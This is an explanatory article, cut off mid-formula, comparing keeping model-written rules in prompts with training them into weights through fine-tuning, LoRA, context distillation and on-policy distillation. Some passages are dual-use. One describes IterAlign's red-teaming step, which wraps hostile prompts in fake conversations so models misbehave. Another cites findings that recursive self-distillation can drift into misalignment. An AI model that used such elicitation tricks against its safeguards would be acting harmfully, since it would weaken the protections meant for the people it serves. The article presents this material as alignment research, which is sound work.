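# Learned rules for language models: keeping them in the prompt or training them into the weights

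## What is an induced principle, and where can it be kept?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, learn from large amounts of text how to continue any text they receive. They make mistakes, often the same kind repeatedly, and developers can show a model a record of these mistakes and have it write a rule. An *induced principle*, or learned rule, is a general instruction in plain language that a model wrote after examining failures or past attempts. Developers can keep the rule as text that the model reads each time someone uses the model, or they can train the model until it behaves as though it had read the rule, then leave the text out.

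Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant on its website. A parent writes that her daughter has a fever and asks how much paracetamol syrup to give. The assistant names a dose without asking the child's weight, which the right dose depends on. A pharmacist flags the conversation. The company gives a language model the transcript and the pharmacist's note and asks for a general lesson. The model writes, "ask for age and weight before giving a child's dose". That sentence is an induced principle. It doesn't mention paracetamol or this girl, so it also applies when another parent asks about an antihistamine.

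Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, obtained rules in much this way. They gave a model a few problems with the right answers, collected its wrong solutions, and had it explain each error and draw a lesson from it. In their illustration, a model gives the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3 as 2 instead of −2, then writes that logarithm problems call for care with the powers of the base. For questions that mix reading and arithmetic, a model wrote the rule "only round as a final step".

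Induced principles should be general, but models don't always write them that way. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, Google's Gemini Pro wrote principles that Zhang and colleagues judged correct but too closely tied to the examples behind them. With these principles in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 28.25% to 23.70%. Condensing them into about five broader principles recovered less than half of the loss.

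### Rules, examples and rewards

The pharmacy rule is an induced principle because of its origin, though a person could have written it word for word. A rule's origin tends to be easier to see in a long list than in a single rule. In *ITERALIGN*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) had a strong model read the bad answers that weaker models gave to hostile prompts and propose rules against them. The first rules for one small chat model include a ban on encouraging violence or cruelty, which people would have thought of anyway. By round 78 the list includes "Double-check calculations to avoid errors", which responds to a weakness this model had shown.

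Chen and colleagues favor letting a model write the principles partly because the people who draw up a *constitution*, a written list of principles for guiding or training a model, bring their own biases to it and may know too little about the domain. But the model writing the rules has biases and blind spots too, and Chen and colleagues expect the stronger model that proposed the rules to roughly limit how safe the finished model can become. Model-written lists can also contain irrelevant text. One entry in theirs begins by remarking that a message was neutral and contained no harmful language, before stating the rule that the assistant should stay unbiased and helpful.

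A worked example does a similar job to a rule by demonstrating the behavior. For the pharmacy, it would be a complete exchange in which the assistant asks what the child weighs and then gives the dose. Developers commonly put three to eight examples in the prompt and leave the model to infer what they have in common. The model may infer something too narrow, such as asking about weight only when the medicine is paracetamol, or something irrelevant, such as opening every reply with a question. A rule states the lesson explicitly, but a one-line rule doesn't convey tone and format as an example does. Zhang and colleagues kept their worked examples in the prompt and added the principles to them.

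A numerical reward carries less information than either. Such rewards are used in reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. The pharmacy's bad answer might earn 0.1 out of 1, and nobody could tell from that score whether the fault lay in the dose, the tone or the missing question. Training on thousands of scored answers can still push the model towards asking about weight, but nobody can work out that lesson from the scores, and there is no written rule for a pharmacist to approve.

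### Prompts, weights and adapters

A *prompt* is the input that a model processes to produce an output. It includes what the user types and anything the company running the assistant (the operator) adds. A *system prompt* is text that the operator places before the user's message on every call, or request to the model. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. A prompt does not change the model, so its contents carry over to the next call only if the new prompt includes them.

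The *weights* are the numbers inside the model that determine its output for a given prompt. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and after release they usually stay fixed. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights of an existing model by training it further on additional data. In its simplest form, developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely.

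Fine-tuning all the weights of GPT-3 yields a second model as big as the first, about 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much lighter way. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. At many points inside a model, the program multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a large table of weights, *W₀*. LoRA leaves *W₀* as it is and adds a second term, so that the result becomes

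*h* = *W₀x* + *BAx*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables and training changes only those two. If *W₀* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, with *r* (the rank) far smaller than *d* or *k*. The main tables in GPT-3 are 12,288 by 12,288, which makes about 151 million numbers each. With *r* set to 4, *B* and *A* together hold fewer than 100,000. Such a set of added weights is a *LoRA adapter*, and for GPT-3 it came to about 35 megabytes. Since the addition is a separate term, an operator can merge it into the main weights, subtract it again or swap in a different one.

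*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines an AI model as its trained parameters and their architecture. Under this definition, a rule in an adapter is part of the model, while a rule in the system prompt is an input, however strongly it shapes the answers. The distinction matters legally in the European Union, where a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model and puts the result on the market may itself become a provider with obligations under the AI Act. The law leaves unclear how much the model must change for this to happen.

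### One rule, two paths

Suppose the pharmacy chain has reviewed a few months of bad conversations and now has a *rule list* of 40 learned rules. Line 17 is the rule about children's doses. On the first path, the company pastes the whole list into the system prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The result is a *prompted model*, which processes all 40 lines on every call, even when a customer only asks whether the shop opens on Sunday. A pharmacist who wants line 17 to mention kidney disease can edit the file, and the new wording applies from the next call.

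On the second path, the company collects 2,000 old conversations about children's medicines. In *rule-guided revision*, a model receives each parent's question, the old answer and the rule, and rewrites the answer to follow the rule. Where the old answer named a dose, the model replaces it with a question about the child's age and weight. The company then fine-tunes the assistant on the questions and rewritten answers, without the rule. If the training works, this *trained model* asks about age and weight even when the system prompt is empty.

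The model that wrote the rule generalized from one failure, and the revision step then turned the rule back into 2,000 specific cases. The trained model learns from those cases. If they all concern fever medicine, it may not ask the same question about an antihistamine. Line 17 explicitly covers both, though a model that reads it may still not follow it.

### How the choice arose

The idea of moving a prompt into the weights is older than having models write their own rules. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) looked for simple ways to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. They began with a prompt of 14 made-up conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all. It worked surprisingly well. The models often steered away from harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations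 showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

But a standing prompt took up space in the context window, which also limited how long the prompt could be. Their models had a window of 8,192 tokens, so even at one token per word the 14 conversations filled more than half of it. Without special arrangements, the computer also used processing and memory on the same text every time. Both problems are less serious now, because context windows have grown and operators can store the processed form of a prompt for reuse, but neither has gone away.

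Fine-tuning a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from prompting it, as Askell and colleagues explained. If a prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a model will confidently continue with 64. A model fine-tuned on that same list will not start its next text with 64, although it will quickly pick up the pattern if someone else begins to count. The model treats a prompt as its current situation, but fine-tuning on the prompt teaches it that texts of this kind are common. The prompt also had only 14 conversations, a tiny training set that a model can easily overfit.

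Askell and colleagues used *context distillation*, which trains a copy of the model without the prompt until its predictions match those of a copy that has the prompt. The distilled copy did about as well as the prompted one on many but not all of their tests. Contractors who chatted with both preferred the prompted copy about 53% of the time, which the researchers took as weak evidence that the distilled copy was slightly worse.

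That prompt contained examples, but Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied the method to written task instructions, which are closer to a list of rules. They observed that a model loses whatever it gains from a prompt when the prompt is removed, and that the instructions can be more than ten times as long as the task itself. In their test with task descriptions and a few examples, the trained model needed 11.1 times fewer tokens per question than the model given the full text.

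Later work also used rules that a model wrote for itself. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a model solve mathematics problems and play text-based games, then write "experience items" from its own attempts. The model never saw the correct answers to the mathematics problems, so it drew those items from its past attempts in general, not only from known failures. The researchers tried the items in the prompt and also trained them into the weights, comparing the two methods on the same learned text. In *Flux-OPD* (2026), a larger teacher model reads eight of a smaller model's attempts and notes lessons that apply across the task, and the smaller model trains on them. The teacher writes a new list at every update, so there is no lasting set of rules for a person to keep.

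*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) argues that safety and alignment prompts are "prime candidates" for moving into the weights, because they otherwise have to stay in the context window for as long as the assistant is in service. This argument is about saving context space, and it leaves open whether a model follows a safety rule as reliably after the move. The safety task in the experiments of Ye and colleagues had the model classify tweets and hateful posts, which is some way from testing whether it keeps to a rule about its own conduct.

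### Five points of comparison

The pharmacy chain's choice depends on five things. It will care most about how well the assistant follows the rule, measured by how many of a hundred parents who ask for a dose are asked for the child's weight before they get a number. The company also needs to know how long the behaviour lasts. The assistant might ask at the start of a conversation but stop by the thirtieth message, give a dose without asking when a parent insists, or stop asking after the company trains it on something unrelated, such as the new loyalty scheme.

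A rule kept in the prompt is also easier to inspect and withdraw. A regulator can read it on line 17 of the list, and deleting that line withdraws it. When the rule is trained into the weights, the regulator can examine the training data and the old rule list, if the company kept it, and put questions to the assistant. Withdrawing the rule then requires retraining the model or unloading an adapter, which may carry other rules too.

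Finally, the cost of keeping the rules in the prompt depends heavily on traffic. At fifteen words each, the 40 rules add 600 words to every call. For a single shop with ten enquiries a day, the added cost would be negligible. For a chain that handles a million calls a day, the model would process 600 million extra words daily, and the price of a training run might seem small by comparison, provided the rules do not change every week.

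## How does a rule kept in the prompt work, and where does it fail?

To keep rules in the prompt, the pharmacy chain would repeat the same steps every week or so. A model draws a lesson from the latest bad conversations, and the company tests it, perhaps by having the assistant answer the same parent again with the new line in its prompt. If the assistant now asks what the child weighs, the company adds the line to its list of rules. From then on, the software puts the list, or the part that looks relevant, in front of each customer's message. The rules help only if the text is good and the model acts on it.

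LEAP (Zhang et al., 2024) is an early, simple form of this. The model writes a list of principles once for each task, and the same list then precedes every test question. A fixed list suits an exam, where the questions resemble each other, but a pharmacy has new failures every week and needs a list that can grow.

### Playbooks and skill files

As a list of rules grows, a model that rewrites all of it each time it learns something can lose one rule while editing another. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model carries a memory of useful strategies and code from one problem to the next and revises it after each answer. Agentic Context Engineering instead keeps a playbook of separate numbered entries and counts how often each one helped or hurt. Software adds or changes individual entries and leaves the rest unchanged.

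Another way to cope is to split the text up and load each part only when it is needed. A *skill* is a file of instructions for one kind of task, written for an *agent*, a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an open format in which each skill has a name, a short description and a body of instructions, with optional reference documents and scripts. Agents usually keep the names and descriptions of all skills in the prompt and open a body only when its description seems to match the task. Thea, the robot-control system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), likewise brings in domain knowledge only when the situation calls for it.

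The pharmacy could put line 17 in a skill with the description "use when a customer asks how much medicine to give a child". The assistant would then have almost nothing extra to read when a customer asks about Sunday opening hours. But if a father writes "he's burning up, is one spoonful OK?", the assistant has to recognize that this message fits the description before it can read the rule.

### Testing a rule before keeping it

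*SKILL-KD* (Shi, Dou and colleagues, 2026) stores four things with each rule: a title, the instruction, the reason for adding the rule, and a link to the attempts that prompted it. The working agent reads only the title and the instruction. The other two fields go into an edit history for the model that maintains the list.

Their method starts when a small "student" model fails a task. A stronger "teacher" model tries the same task, and the maintaining model compares the two attempts and drafts a rule. The student then tries again with the draft in its prompt. If it succeeds, the rule stays. If it fails, the maintaining model rewrites the rule based on the new attempt, for up to three rounds. If the student still fails, the list stays unchanged. Before saving anything, the maintaining model can look up the attempts behind related rules and decide whether to add a rule, change or delete an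 old one, or skip the draft as too specific.

With these rules in its prompt, a small Qwen model averaged 66.8% on five sets of tasks, including spreadsheet editing and mathematics, up from 43.5%. When the researchers removed the retries and put the first draft of each rule straight onto the list, the average was 59.0%. Part of that drop probably comes from losing the chance to reword a rule that hadn't worked. The test of a rule is narrow, because the student faces the same task that the rule came from, and a second attempt can also succeed by luck.

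In *D-Skill*, Yuan, Li and Gonzalez (2026) also use an analyst model to compare a teacher's and a student's attempts at the same task, but it works through a set list of points, such as what each one looked up before acting and how each checked its result. It may draw at most three lessons from a pair of attempts, and each lesson must cite evidence from the attempts and apply beyond that task. Some lessons describe what the student did, what the teacher did instead and how to close the gap, while others record good habits that both already had. A second model turns the lessons into edits, removes duplicates, settles conflicts and merges the result into one document. The method does not test the lessons by rerunning the student or consulting an answer key.

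On spreadsheet tasks, this document raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 25.3 to 73.3, while the teacher scored 79.3. For chess puzzles, Yuan and colleagues also passed their lessons to SkillOpt, a system that accepts an edit only if it improves the score on tasks set aside for testing. The student scored 36.9 with that test and 39.0 without it, a difference well within the noise. This suggests that good rules don't always depend on testing edits before accepting them. Requiring general lessons backed by evidence, and merging many of them at once, may partly replace the test.

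### Text that makes no difference, or does harm

These gains come from rules written for a particular model after studying its mistakes. Ready-made text has helped less. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public software engineering skills, with ten programming tasks written to exercise each one. Four combinations of agent software and model attempted every task with and without the skill, giving 3,920 pairs of runs, and automatic tests marked the results.

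Han and colleagues found no statistically significant effect for 92 of the 98 skills. Four helped and two did harm. The average share of tests passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. With only ten tasks per skill, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result is still discouraging, particularly because the researchers loaded each skill by explicit command, so the agent never had to work out for itself that it needed one.

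The most useful skill was an instruction to use a standard library for reading configuration settings, which agents often didn't do on their own. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without the skill. Many of the other 20 wrote their own loader, which then failed the tests.

In one of the harmful cases, the task asked for four files in a folder named `ci/`. The skill contained a template for this sort of file, but the template's first line gave a different folder. The agent copied the template, including the location, and failed 14 of 16 tests, all of which it had passed without the skill. In 39 of the 118 pairs where the agent lost at least half the marks with the skill, the tests reported the file as missing or misplaced, always in the run with the skill.

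A skill's effect also depended on what the agent already did well. When the researchers kept the same model and changed only the software around it, 40 of the 98 skills went from helping to hurting or the reverse.

Skills that models write from experience improve performance on average, but not reliably. Huang and colleagues had five models write skills from the past runs of six models in five areas of work, then gave each skill back to the model whose runs it came from. Scores rose in 75% of the combinations and fell in 25%. In a simulated household, 47% of the skills lowered scores. Models that were good at a task weren't necessarily good at writing skills for it. GPT-5.4 had the best unaided score on spreadsheets, but the spreadsheet skills it wrote helped least.

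### Rules that fit only the case they came from

A model that writes a rule after a failure is working from one case, and the quickest fix is often a rule about that case. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from counting objects. "List each item in the input one by one" before counting is a broad rule, whereas a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables helps only when the input includes tomatoes.

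Researchers studied systems that improve a prompt over many rounds, with one model criticising the answers and rewriting the instructions. They developed prompts on puzzles about three objects and then tested them on puzzles about five and seven. On five-object logic puzzles, the small model Phi-3.5-Mini scored 57.0% with a plain request to reason step by step, compared with 46.1% with the prompt from one such system, TextGrad, and 43.4% with the prompt from another, REVOLVE. But on a different puzzle with Llama 3.1 8B, both systems beat the plain prompt by more than ten points.

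The proposed remedy, TextReg, sorts each proposed correction into a general rule, a patch for one case or a change of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also tracks which rules recur, since a rule suggested by several failures is more likely to be general. On the five-object logic puzzles, TextReg brought Phi back to 57.9%, barely above the plain prompt, and it did better on harder tracking puzzles. All the models in these tests were small and a few years old, and stronger models may ignore a silly rule more easily.

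Overfitted rules can also pass a test. When Shi and colleagues removed the edit history from their system, its list for spreadsheet tasks grew to 50 rules. Each had passed its retry, but some were repairs to particular cells such as P6:Q6. The full system merged the same lessons into six rules and scored 24.3% on new spreadsheet tasks, against 14.6% for the longer list. In another case, a rule about whether to include units in an answer changed back and forth with each new example. A playbook edited entry by entry could have the same problem unless whoever edits an entry can see why it's there.

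### How many rules a model can keep at once

Even if all 40 of the pharmacy's rules are good, the assistant still has to follow them together. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. When models made errors, they mostly left the word out altogether. Their tendency to favour words near the top of the list was strongest at around 150 to 200 words.

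Those figures are out of date. In May 2026, Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, described its rerun of the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included every word from a 500-word list, so Arize made the list longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750, and GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000.

The test is easy because each required word needs to appear only once and hardly interferes with the others. Even so, a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words misses 50. A pharmacy cares whether a given answer broke any rule, which is a much stricter standard. If a model keeps each rule with probability *p*, and lapses are independent, it keeps all *k* rules with probability *pᵏ*. At 98% per rule, it would keep all 40 in about 45% of its answers.

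Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested models against this stricter standard by having them write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules at once. Five of the rules were always the same, including an exact closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the percentage of essays that broke no rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
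|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Changing the layout of the rules made little consistent difference. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and left one about the same, so an operator has to test this on its own model.

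Models can follow far fewer rules at once when the rules are harder. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on combinations of up to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter, writing exactly three paragraphs and using no word longer than eight letters. The average share of rules kept fell slowly with the number of rules *k*, roughly as 72% × 0.922^(*k*−1). With eight rules, the models kept each one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. If the rules were independent, a 41% rate for each would mean keeping all eight about 0.08% of the time. The real figure is higher, presumably because it mixes strong models with weak ones and easy rules with hard ones. GPT-5.5, which handled thousands of required words for Arize, was the best of the 15, but it kept every rule in fewer than half its answers once there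 were seven.

There is no single number of rules that a model can follow. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to measure one with a very simple kind of rule, replacing one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older model, could follow 37 or 38 such rules at 95% accuracy, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

Unlike in these tests, most of the 40 lines on the pharmacy's list don't apply to any given customer. That makes the job easier, but the assistant has to notice when one does. Kutomanov's review of earlier work includes a test closer to this situation, built from the real instructions of agent applications, which contain many "if this, then that" conditions. The best model fully complied with fewer than 30% of those instructions. The review also warns that measured compliance can depend on how it is checked. With ten instructions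 at once, a model acting as judge passed 65.7% of the answers as fully compliant, while a program that checked each rule passed 21.3%.

### Why a model can read a rule and not apply it

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the whole prompt and everything the model learned in training affect which token comes next. A rule in the prompt is therefore only one influence on the answer, unlike a rule in ordinary software, which runs whenever its condition is true. Line 17 makes a question about the child's weight more likely, but a parent's urgent request for a number makes a number more likely, and so do the many training texts in which somebody simply answers such a question. Unless the model writes out a check of its own draft, nothing compares the answer with the list before the customer sees it.

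Models sometimes break a rule because it has too little influence when it matters. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which models had to follow rules about the form of an answer while also doing a second task, such as a chain of arithmetic problems. Compliance dropped, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored it to between 90% and 100%, so the models could evidently follow the rule as worded. Long conversations also weaken the effect of instructions given at the start.

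Other rules are hard to keep up while writing. Vasileva gave partial credit for near misses, so a 48-word answer to a request for 50 words scored about 0.96 although it failed. Adding more rules hurt most where models came close but often failed, as with length and structure requirements that force the model to keep count throughout. Rules that come down to a single yes-or-no decision held up well. Asking for a child's weight looks more like a yes-or-no rule, which is mildly encouraging for the pharmacy, though none of these studies tested such a rule.

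A model may also follow other text instead of the rule, like the agent that relied on the folder in its template rather than the one in its task. Sometimes the model can't do what the rule asks. Yuan and colleagues point out that written guidance can improve planning or checking but can't supply a skill the model lacks, such as deeper calculation.

Vasileva tried to improve compliance without changing the models. Asking for a plan before the answer made no difference. Letting the model correct its own answer, or taking the best of five attempts, allowed only one or two more rules before performance collapsed. Choosing rules that go well together didn't help, because the failures were nearly independent. A higher chance of keeping each individual rule did help.

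## How is a rule trained into a model's weights?

Training is a direct way to make a model more likely to follow each rule. But training can only push a model towards particular outputs, such as an answer or a set of probabilities for the next token, so developers first have to turn the rule into outputs like these. Most methods do this by having a model read the rule and respond to questions, then training a model that hasn't read the rule to respond the same way. The methods differ mainly in who writes the training text and how they measure the difference between the two models.

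### Training on revised answers

The simplest method is the pharmacy's second path, in which a model rewrites old answers to follow line 17 and the company fine-tunes the assistant on the rewritten answers. IterAlign, built by Chen and colleagues, runs the whole loop with very little human work. Each round has five steps.

1. A program sends the model a batch of hostile prompts. It wraps each one in a sample conversation where an assistant happily helps with harmful requests, which makes the model more likely to misbehave.
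2. GPT-3.5 Turbo acts as the judge and labels each answer positive or negative.
3. GPT-4 reads the negative answers, along with the prompts that caused them, and writes specific rules against what went wrong.
4. The original model checks its own answer against each rule in turn, in random order, and rewrites the answer where it falls short.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model on the final versions.

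The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, the *loss*:

*L* = −Σᵢ log *p*(*yᵢ* | all the text before *yᵢ*)

Here *yᵢ* is the *i*-th token of the revised answer and *p* is the probability that the model gave it. A token with a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a 1% chance adds 4.6. If the pharmacy's assistant would normally open with a dose and the revised answer opens with "How much does she weigh?", much of the loss comes from the first word or two, because the rest of the question is easy to predict after that.

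The judge finds fewer answers to correct as training goes on. In Chen and colleagues' largest set of hostile prompts, which had 38,961 transcripts, the judge found bad answers in only 81 batches, mostly early ones.

Chen and colleagues report a gain in harmlessness of up to 13.5%. Their detailed results show slightly larger gains in percentage points, from 62.1% to 77.6% for Llama-2-7B and from 79.3% to 93.1% for Vicuna-7B. The test asks a model to pick the better of two answers, and its harmlessness part has fewer than 60 questions, so these gains amount to nine and eight more correct choices. Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had already trained on human feedback, got one more question right. All of these were small models from 2023, and the researchers trained each one once and ran no significance tests.

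One of their comparisons is probably wrong. They report that IterAlign raised the plain Llama-2-7B's overall score to 81.4%, above the 78.3% of Meta's chat version. But that figure can't be the average of the four category scores, which are 65.5%, 69.5%, 63.9% and 81.4%. The true figure is about 69%.

After the model revised its answers in step 4, the judge found no bad ones left. This was an easy check, so it doesn't show that the rules work perfectly as text or that training is unnecessary. The model was revising an existing draft and considered one rule at a time, whereas a prompted model has to answer a new question with the whole list of rules in its prompt. The judge was also the same model that had flagged the drafts.

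Chen and colleagues then compared their trained models on the benchmark only with untrained models that had no rules in their prompts, so their results can't show how training compares with putting the rules in the prompt.

### Matching a model that has read the rule

A revised answer gives the model in training only one example of what a rule-reading model might write. The rule-reading model also had a probability for every token it could have chosen at each point. Context distillation uses those probabilities. Askell and colleagues wrote its loss as

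*L* = *D*( *p₀*(*X* | *C*) ‖ *p*(*X*) )

where *C* is the text in the prompt, *X* is some other text, *p₀* is the original model and *p* is the copy in training. *D* is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. To compute *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), take each possible outcome, multiply its probability under *P* by the logarithm of *P*/*Q*, and add up the results. The total is zero when the two sets are identical. The loss is therefore zero when the copy, without the prompt, predicts exactly what the original predicts with it.

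Fine-tuning on the rule's own text would not do this, as the example of counting from 1 to 63 showed. If the pharmacy fine-tuned its assistant on line 17 a thousand times, the assistant would learn to recite line 17 very well but might still give the next parent a dose.

Askell and colleagues took *X* from a large body of ordinary text. Snell and colleagues adapted the method to particular tasks. The developer writes a template with full instructions for the teacher and a shorter one with few or no instructions for the student. Both start from the same weights, and the teacher's stay frozen. The developer also supplies sample questions and a small function that extracts the final answer from the teacher's output. The teacher can then reason at length while the student learns to give the conclusion directly. Storing a probability for each of 50,000 to 100,000 possible tokens takes a lot of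 memory, so Snell and colleagues approximated the teacher's probabilities with 100 sampled tokens.

Fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers is a rougher version of the same thing. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes it as approximating this KL divergence from a single sample. Suppose a teacher that reads the rule asks about weight in 70% of its replies and about age in 30%. One reply contains only one of those questions, but thousands of replies will contain them in close to these proportions.

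Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models*, went further and also matched the model's internal workings. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Their method, rule distillation, adds a second term to the loss:

*L* = *L*_outputs + α *L*_hidden

The first term is the KL divergence between the two models' output probabilities. The second, weighted by α, is the average squared difference between their hidden states, layer by layer. They reasoned that the teacher absorbs the rule in its upper layers before it writes anything, so copying only the final probabilities loses information.

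They tested this on three rules. One defined a new arithmetic operation, "@@@", which adds two numbers and then adds 1. Another required the model to refuse harmful requests even when the user presents them as role-play. The third required negative answers about the environmental policies of a fictional president called Bob and positive answers about the rest of his politics. For the arithmetic rule, they trained on numbers with up to two digits and also tested numbers with three and four. They report that the method needed fewer examples than ordinary fine-tuning and generalized better.

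Their teachers sometimes misapplied the rule, and a student would learn those errors too. Yang and colleagues corrected the wrong answers by hand and briefly trained the teacher on the corrections, with the rule still in its prompt, before distilling. The pharmacy would face the same problem if its assistant misread line 17 and asked for the parent's weight. Half of the questions in the safety task were harmless, to check that a model hadn't just learned to refuse everything.

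### Training on the model's own answers

In all of these methods, the student practises on text that a rule-reading model wrote or revised, but in use it has to continue its own text. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. One early mistake can lead the student into text its training never covered, and each further mistake takes it further away. For example, the pharmacy's trained assistant might open with "You can give her". A model that had read line 17 would rarely start like that, so the training data would hold few examples of how to recover with "but tell me her weight first".

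On-policy training uses answers that the student wrote itself. Ye and colleagues combined this with context distillation. The student answers a question without the rules. The teacher then processes the rules, the question and the student's answer together, and produces its own probabilities at each point in that answer. The loss is

*L* = (1/*T*) Σₜ *D*( *Sₜ* ‖ *Rₜ* )

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, *Sₜ* is the student's set of probabilities for token *t*, and *Rₜ* is the set from the teacher that has the rules. The researchers then adjust the student's weights and have it write new answers. They ran 50 such steps with 128 examples in each, and they limited the sum inside *D* to the student's 256 most likely tokens.

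The student now comes before the teacher inside *D*, whereas Askell's loss puts the teacher first. Askell's order is called *forward* KL and this one *reverse* KL. The order matters because *D* weights each outcome by its probability under the model that comes first.

Suppose the assistant has only three possible replies to a parent who asks for a dose: it can ask for the child's weight, send the parent to a pharmacist, or name a dose straight away. The teacher, with line 17 in its prompt, almost never names a dose. Two students have each learned to imitate the teacher imperfectly.

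| | Asks weight | Sends to pharmacist | Names a dose | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with the rule | 50% | 48% | 2% | | |
| Student A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Student B | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Forward KL favours student A, even though A breaks the rule in 30% of its replies. Student B rarely sends anyone to the pharmacist, while the teacher does so about half the time, and this adds a large term to B's sum: 0.48 × log(0.48/0.08) = 0.86. Student A's forbidden doses hardly affect its sum, because forward KL weights each reply by the teacher's probability, which is only 0.02 for that reply.

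Reverse KL favours student B. The sum for student A now includes 0.30 × log(0.30/0.02) = 0.81, because student A often does something the teacher almost never does. Student B loses variety, but it keeps the rule as often as the teacher does. For a rule that forbids something, losing variety is usually better than breaking the rule more often.

Both measures are lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, so the choice between them matters only when the student can't do that or when training stops early. In practice, the loss also applies to each token rather than to whole replies. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* points out that on-policy distillation combines two separate choices, training on the student's own text and using reverse KL, so a gain over older methods could come from either.

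Reverse KL also has a weakness. A reply that the student would almost never produce has almost no influence on the loss, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. Thinking Machines notes that ordinary fine-tuning can introduce tokens the model would never have produced, while reverse KL sharpens choices it already makes. An assistant that never asks about weight may therefore need some fine-tuning on written examples first. Computing the loss over the student's 256 most likely tokens, as Ye and colleagues did, helps a little because it includes tokens that the student ranked highly but didn't write.

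The teacher's feedback is also more specific than a reward. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalized the words where the reasoning went wrong, but did not penalize the wrong final answer because it followed predictably from the text before it.

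Ye and colleagues also tried using the same weights for teacher and student, so that both changed during training. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, this scored 18.8%, compared with 53.9% with a frozen teacher, and training sometimes went wrong. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) raises the more worrying possibility that a model which repeatedly learns from itself can become misaligned even when each round looks harmless. The pharmacy would do well to keep its original model as the teacher and test each new version against it.

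On-policy distillation can also train in a general disposition. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted models that are cautious with money and other resources, but not timid. Such a model should take a certain $40 over a coin flip for $100, yet prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. They wrote constitutions of 8 to 13 statements and put each constitution in the system prompt of a frozen teacher. They then trained a LoRA adapter on the student's answers to 960 open-ended situations, using reverse KL for 500 steps. They left two-option menus with stated probabilities out of the training situations so that the test would use a format the student hadn't practised.

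Constitutions written as statements of character, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on all four models than those written as procedures beginning "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control". Most learned rules, including line 17, look more like procedures. The pharmacy might get better results by training on "I never suggest a child's dose without knowing the child's weight", although the study did not include a rule with one exact trigger. All four models followed the constitution well when it was in the prompt, but the two Gemma models learned it through training much more fully than the two Qwen models did.

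### Training on pairs of answers

Another approach gives the model two answers to the same question and trains it to prefer one. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model first learns from its own revised answers, and then an AI's comparisons between answers train a separate reward model that guides reinforcement learning. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), which reproduced the process on Llama 3-8B, replaced that second stage with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. Its loss for one pair is

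*L* = −log σ( β [ log(*p*(*y⁺*)/*p₀*(*y⁺*)) − log(*p*(*y⁻*)/*p₀*(*y⁻*)) ] )

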